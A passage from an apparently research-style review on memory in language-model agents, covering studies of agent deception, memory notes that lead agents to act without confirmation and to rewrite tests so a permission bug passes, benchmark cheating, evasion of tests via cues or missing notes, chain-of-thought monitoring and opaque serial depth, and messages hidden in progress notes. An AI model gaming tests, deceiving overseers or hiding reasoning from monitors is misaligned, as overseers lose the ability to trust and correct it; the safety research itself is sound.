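- Users can add and delete them.
- Users can detach them from the rest of the system.
- The agent itself can't edit them.

DeChant cites as evidence about deception a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure. It received an illegal insider tip and later had to report its trade to a manager. It deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about memory, because the tip and the trade were in the model's transcript with or without the scratchpad. The scratchpad may have increased deception mainly by letting the model reason more.

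Shkolnikov recreated the scenario in 2026 with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, putting everything the models needed in the prompt. When the prompt said that the manager didn't know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did know. The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. In a separate comparison, describing a concealment tactic rather than only a motive raised the preference by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Changing the prompt can therefore change how much a model conceals, even if what it remembers from earlier sessions stays the same.

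*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with and without a memory of other agents' honesty. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini competed for resources in a shared environment and could announce whom they would attack next. Some lied even without permission. In some runs, each agent also saw a record of how truthful its neighbours had been. The environment collapsed in 13% of runs without this record and in none with it, although the number of attacks barely changed. Because the record covered only other agents' honesty, the experiment is better evidence of how memory affects agents who are lied to than of how much memory an agent needs to deceive.

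### Harm from memory without a deceptive aim

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports that memories of harmless work can make agents dangerous. The agents first did 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. They wrote notes for later sessions, then received 300 simulated high-stakes requests that called for asking the user or running a check before acting.

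Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of scenario, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The chores all involved code, but the notes increased unsafe behavior about as much in everyday tasks as in coding tasks.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for code that was correct. They then worked on code that had a broken safeguard but correct tests. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. Without notes, the agents never hid this defect in 15 attempts. In 33 of 60 attempts with notes, they changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, usually by rewriting it to expect the faulty result. On ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task's specification, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from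 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest Claude model tested, barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

A test that passes on broken code misleads whoever relies on it, so the outcome resembles deception. But the agents were repeating a repair that had been right before, and no adversary had planted the notes. The agents also needed very little memory. One note, less than a hundred characters long, recorded that the user didn't want to confirm actions and that the agent should proceed. A memory limit small enough to exclude that note would also exclude most useful ones.

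These results support DeChant's warning about unforeseen uses of memory. They also show that making memories readable has limits. Liang and colleagues read the notes and judged 93% of the permission notes to be broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth didn't reliably predict how often it led to unsafe actions. Replacing the notes with the original transcript usually reduced the harm, though Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes.

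### Tests that an agent can't remember

Testers can benefit from an agent's forgetting. Bobble, the investment bot, stayed honest because it couldn't tell its free trial from the real account. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a tester who runs copies of an agent from the same starting state, so no copy knows how many tests came before or whether its current task is real. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition absentmindedness, after the example of a driver who can't tell which exit he has reached.

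Kovařík and colleagues work through a case with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real uses. The tester releases the agent only if it passes every test. Like Bobble, the agent behaves well with the same probability p each time. Suppose misbehaving in a real use is worth 1 to the agent and behaving well is worth u. With N tests, it expects

p^N · [ (1 − p) + p · u ]

per planned use. This is highest at p = N / ((N + 1)(1 − u)), or at p = 1 if that expression is above 1. The middle row of the table is their example, and the other two follow from the formula.

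| Value of behaving well (u) | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing all tests | Average misdeeds in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 99.9% | 37% | 10 |
| −0.01 | 98.9% | 0.002% | 109 |

An agent that gains even slightly from honest work never misbehaves, because it would lose all 10,000 uses if it failed one test. An agent that would rather stay unused than work honestly takes more risks, and the tests nearly always detect it. Chen and colleagues study this second type of agent and prove that, with enough tests, the tester can make detection as close to certain as they like.

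An agent that remembers its tests can behave well until they end. The tester can hide the end point by drawing the number of tests at random, but only if something binds the tester to release the agent after that number. Chen and colleagues show that without this commitment, the tester does no better than by deciding without any tests. After the largest possible number of tests, the agent knows that the next task is real, so it misbehaves if it is misaligned. Its good behaviour up to that point gives the tester no information about whether it is misaligned.

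An agent that forgets can still use cues. Suppose one real task in a hundred contains something that no test contains. The agent in the middle row can misbehave when it sees that cue and behave well otherwise. It then passes every test, however many there are, and averages about 100 successful misdeeds. Without the cue, it averaged fewer than four, allowing for its 63% chance of failing the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests still catch the agents they study if every cue has at least some fixed chance of appearing in each test.

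An agent can also use its memory to tell whether it is being tested. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that effective evaluation requires the agent to forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. If released agents carry months of notes and tested copies start with empty files, an agent can tell which tasks are real by checking for notes. To prevent this, a tester would have to give the copies convincing notes or have the released agents work without notes as well.

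### Records that help people audit an agent

People can't check what an agent did if there is no record of it, and DeChant counts monitoring, control and explanation among the benefits of episodic memory. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studies agents whose raters see only part of their work. Training these agents to succeed at their tasks drove their deception rate to nearly 100%, because hidden actions improved their success and raters rarely inspected the whole history. A training method the paper proposes reduced the rate to nearly zero.

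Software can log every action an agent takes without adding to the agent's memory, as long as it keeps the log where the agent can never read it, because the log then can't influence the agent's later choices. People can compare the agent's reports with the log and catch even an agent that always denies everything. But if they want the agent to explain what it did, it has to read the log, which adds to its memory. They can avoid this by giving the log to a separate copy of the agent that takes no further part in the task.

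## Whether long-horizon planning needs memory in language-model agents

An agent needs almost no run-time memory to follow a plan, however long, that is already in its fixed rule, like the table for the maze. To work out a new plan, it needs memory for intermediate results while it is thinking. To keep track of its progress, it needs memory that lasts as long as the task, unless its surroundings show what it has already done.

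*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that people often conflate: the number of steps a task takes, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. These can vary independently.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its state

A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that every call to the model starts from scratch. The model's only information about the current task is the text in its context window, the stretch it can read at once. Software around the model makes it an agent by running tools, adding the results to the text and calling the model again. Such an agent can keep state in five places:

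| Place | What it holds | Can a designer cap it? | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | They belong to the fixed rule, unless the system keeps training while it runs | Only in small part |
| Context window | Instructions, conversation, tool results | Yes, by number of tokens | Yes |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts | Yes, and software can delete it after each step | Usually, though it may be incomplete or garbled |
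| Files and notes | Whatever the agent saves outside the window | Only by controlling every place it can write to and read again | Yes, if they are text |
| Hidden state | Vectors of numbers that some designs feed back into the model | Yes, by changing the design | Mostly not |

Most current models have no hidden state in this sense. Their software stores internal results for earlier tokens, but only to save time, since the model could recompute them from the text.

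An agent's context window alone can hold a lot of information. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. Its vocabulary has 262,144 (2^18) tokens, so each token can carry at most 18 bits, and its window of 32,768 tokens can hold up to about 590,000 bits. With the same vocabulary, a window of 128,000 tokens could hold up to 2.3 million bits, and one of a million tokens up to 18 million.

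These are upper limits, because ordinary text is predictable and models don't use every detail of a long text reliably. They are still far above most of the theoretical minimums. One token is enough to count the thousand rounds before a betrayal, so any agent with enough memory to read its instructions can store the count. A log of everything a partner did in those rounds fits in 56 tokens. Even the million bits that elimination needs for the thousand-switch parity puzzle would take up less than half of a 128,000-token window.

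### A million steps from a fixed strategy

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model can follow a given plan with very little memory. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. When earlier researchers asked leading models of 2025 for the whole solution at once, the models rarely succeeded beyond five or six disks.

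Meyerson and colleagues made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A Tower of Hanoi position with 20 disks fits in 32 bits, because there are 3^20 ways to arrange the disks on three pegs. In principle, the agent can choose its next move from the position alone, since the shortest solution never repeats a position. If it also knows the previous move, it can follow a short alternating rule instead of looking up the position in a table with about a million entries.

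Reliability came from voting. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is only one rival answer, a lead of k votes picks the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of an error on each move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly fail within ten thousand moves. Errors weren't fully independent in practice, and one difficult move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

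The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long plan on a few dozen bits, but not that it can devise one that way. (The strategy was the one that models most often proposed when nobody gave them one.)

### Why long reasoning passes through text

To work out a new plan, an agent usually has to consider a step, predict its result, and use that prediction to consider another step. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited amount of this before it outputs any text.

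A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move up the stack or across to the calculations for later tokens, but not back down. The model can use a result from the top layer in the lower layers only by writing a token and then reading it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. People can usually follow this text because models learn to write by imitating human language.

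Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to what this guarantees. A model might write down harmless-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. On easier tasks it doesn't need to write out its reasoning at all, so an overseer has to rely on its habit of thinking aloud, which training could weaken. Some harmful actions also take little reasoning. A plan already in the weights poses the same problem, because the model can follow it one easy step at a time without having to write it out.

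### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write something down. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations where each operation uses the previous one's result. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of 10, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

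The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, not counting circuits of exponential size. Circuits that large could list the answer to every possible input, without any reasoning.

Next, one marks the points in the calculation that people can interpret, normally the input and every token the model writes. If I is the set of these points, and f_u is the function that computes point u from other points in I, then

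opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all u in I.

Nobody can compute the exact hidden depth of a large model, because that would mean searching all possible circuits, but any circuit that performs the same computation gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3, the bounds run from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 · log2 T, where T is the number of tokens in the window. Doubling the window doubles the memory but adds only 20 to this bound.

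Other designs can have far greater depth. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes that people can't interpret the hidden vectors.

| Design | What it passes on without readable text | What the depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing from the top of the stack to the bottom | Number of layers |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each token to the next | Layers plus tokens |
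| Latent reasoning | The top layer's result, fed back in as the next input | Layers times hidden reasoning steps |
| Black-box memory | Vectors saved from one query to the next | Every rewrite of the memory, without limit |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly | Nothing, if each draft is readable text | Number of layers |

Depth should matter for planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on finding optimal plans for Markov decision processes. Ordinary algorithms can find these plans in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, no reasonably small circuit can do so in general if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A model should therefore struggle to do much new planning in a single pass through its layers, even if its context window contains everything it needs to know.

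Low opaque serial depth limits how much computation a model can do in sequence without writing anything down, but it doesn't limit the total. Each written token starts a new pass, so the largest Gemma 3 model can perform up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence over a thousand tokens, and more if it has room to keep writing. Like Turing's forgetful worker, it can carry a calculation of any length through its notes. The limit therefore makes the model leave a written trace of its planning without making it worse at planning.

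### Counting hidden depth in a whole system

In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a more specific rule for what counts as interpretable. A point in the calculation qualifies if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning, and nobody has trained the model to treat the outputs as a code for something else. A designer can check these conditions before training begins.

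The bound on circuit depth is lower if any function of two 32-bit values counts as a single operation. For Gemma 3 1B it is 1,954 instead of 4,490, so depths are comparable only under the same definition. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

This version covers complete agents as well as single models. Summaries of old context, notes in text and written messages between agents add nothing to the depth, but long-term memories that people can't read do add to it. If an agent saves vectors at the end of each session and builds on them in the next, a hundred sessions can produce a chain of hidden reasoning roughly a hundred times as deep as one pass. Two agents with equally large memories can therefore differ greatly in how much hidden reasoning they can do.

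The measure is only a rough guide to what an overseer can see. A chain of thought garbled during training still counts as interpretable. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeated rescaling of a few numbers adds about 12,200 to the depth, although it can't contribute to any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues also report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a much less monitorable chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so either a modest increase in depth greatly reduces monitorability or something else is responsible.

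Models can also learn to do more within the same depth. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent gains in what models can do without writing out their reasoning already cast doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. The paper's training method made chains of thought more informative, but nobody knows yet whether the improvement would survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring.

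### Keeping track of progress

An agent that has a plan may still lose track of which steps it has done. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, simulated projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and requests others again. The agent must do each step once, and only after its prerequisites. In one example, the user mentions a finished step again without asking for a repeat, and the agent should reply that the step is done.

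An open model with 235 billion parameters completed 38% of projects without an error when it could see the whole transcript. Giving it an accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and telling it at every turn what the checklist implied raised it to 84%. When software also blocked actions that broke the rules, the rate was 98%.

The agent had enough memory capacity, since the transcript contained everything it needed and recording the status of fifteen steps, with four possible statuses each, takes only 30 bits. But the model failed to act on this information, and the differences shrank when it reasoned before each turn. A policy with no memory, which attempts whatever the user asks for, completed every project when the software kept a correct record for it and refused wrong actions.

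Agents that lose the record of their work waste effort repeating it. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the history failed, leaving agents with only a short fragment. The agents repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. The damage depends on how much an agent has to track. *ContextBudget* (2026) tested search agents with context windows of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. With two to eight objectives, all the agents produced an answer more than 90% of the time. With 16 or 32 objectives, simpler agents produced one less often, especially when the window was short.

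What an agent keeps in memory can matter more than how much it keeps. In *MemArbiter* (2026), an agent completed 83% of 134 simulated household tasks with a memory budget of 500 tokens, and 93% with 750. An agent that used plain retrieval completed 62% and 67% with the same budgets, and failed every task that involved two objects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) found that retrieving up to five records of past attempts worked better than retrieving one or ten.

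*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of a short progress note that Claude Sonnet 5 kept while working through 168 tasks that involved several apps. At each step, the model rewrote the note to say what it had done and what came next. It completed 79.8% of tasks with the note capped at 128 tokens, 66.1% without the note, and 43.5% with its full history instead of the note. Caps of 64 and 256 tokens gave 77.4% and 78.0%, at most four tasks fewer than the 128-token cap, which could easily be chance.

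The system capped what the model saw at one time, but a separate program kept the entire history and picked out passages for the model at each step, so these figures don't mean that 64 tokens of memory are enough. In 40% of runs across all the benchmarks in the paper, the program brought back a passage it had earlier left out.

Limiting an agent's context window can make it less competent without changing what it tries to do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) cut the window to between 12 and 120 of an experiment's 188 trials. Most models became less accurate at reaching their goals, but their choice of goals hardly changed.

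### A card game played from short prompts

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, kept every prompt bounded through a much longer task, the card game Slay the Spire 2. A run involves hundreds of decisions about fights, routes and which cards to add to a deck, and people win about 16% of runs at the lowest difficulty. For each decision that it sends to the main model, the software writes a new prompt, typically with about 5,000 tokens of material specific to the situation. It never appends the transcript of earlier decisions. Each version of the agent played ten games at the lowest difficulty:

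| Version | Wins |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 3 |
| Fuller prompt | 4 |
| Fuller prompt and strategy guides written by people | 6 |
| Fuller prompt and strategy guides filled in from templates | 6 |
| Fuller prompt, guides written by people and summaries of past games | 6 |

The guides seem to help, but ten games per version are too few to be sure. If the guides made no difference, a gap as large as that between three and six wins would still arise by chance more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). In total, the versions with guides won 18 of 30 games and those without won 7 of 20, but this difference is not significant either (p ≈ 0.15).

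The guides and summaries didn't change during these games, so by the standard count they are part of the fixed rule. The basic version gives better evidence about run-time memory, because it carried no notes from one decision to the next and still won three games. It could do this because the game stores the deck, the player's health and the rest of the state, and the software shows them to the model at each decision. The result fits the theory for visible worlds but provides little evidence about tasks in which the agent has to remember what it can no longer see.

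Cheng and colleagues also ran two public agents that keep a growing transcript, using the same main model. Each lost all five of its games, and one prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. But these agents also differed from the team's own agent in their interfaces and in how many actions they took per call, and one often attempted invalid moves. Cheng and colleagues did not compare bounded and growing prompts in otherwise identical versions of their own agent, and leave that to later work.

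In security testing, an agent has to discover most of the state for itself, and researchers often blame lost memory for its failures. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues tested this in *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) by giving two such systems a lasting record of what they had already examined, and neither did better. In the older system's failed runs that the researchers could review, the agents usually had the evidence they needed but never turned it into a plan.

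This suggests that the limiting factor was planning rather than memory. However, the newer system never lost track of its earlier findings in the main trials, so the extra record had no such lapses to correct. The lack of benefit from more memory also doesn't show that an agent could manage with less.

### Short-lived services

A designer can also limit how long each part of a system lasts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services that each perform a bounded task, instead of a single agent pursuing its own goals over long periods. The Towers of Hanoi system is an extreme version, in which each call to the model makes one move and then ends.

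Each call is stateless, but the system as a whole is not, because software passes the position of the disks to the next call. The safety benefit comes from controlling what the software passes on. In the Towers of Hanoi, the old position and the move determine the new position, so if software checks the new position, the model can't hide a message in it. But the model could hide one in a free-form progress note. At roughly 18 bits per token, even a 64-token note can hold over a thousand bits, enough to record that a test has ended or how many rounds remain before a betrayal.

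Someone also has to divide the work into steps and decide what information each step needs. Meyerson and colleagues took the division as given and left open how a system could find a good one by itself. Their voting also depends on answers short enough for independent attempts to match exactly, which is possible for a chess move but not realistic for a draft of a report.

The same difficulty limits software that keeps the record for the agent. When Zhang and colleagues added their system of refusals to a test in which an agent has to apply an airline's written policy, the 235-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. In another test, the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether the time for a promised action had come. A smaller model did worse on this test when the software enforced its own judgement than when the model just read the transcript. Short-lived services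 therefore suit work with clear steps and checkable results, such as processing orders, much better than research or negotiation, where the agent can't know which details will matter later.
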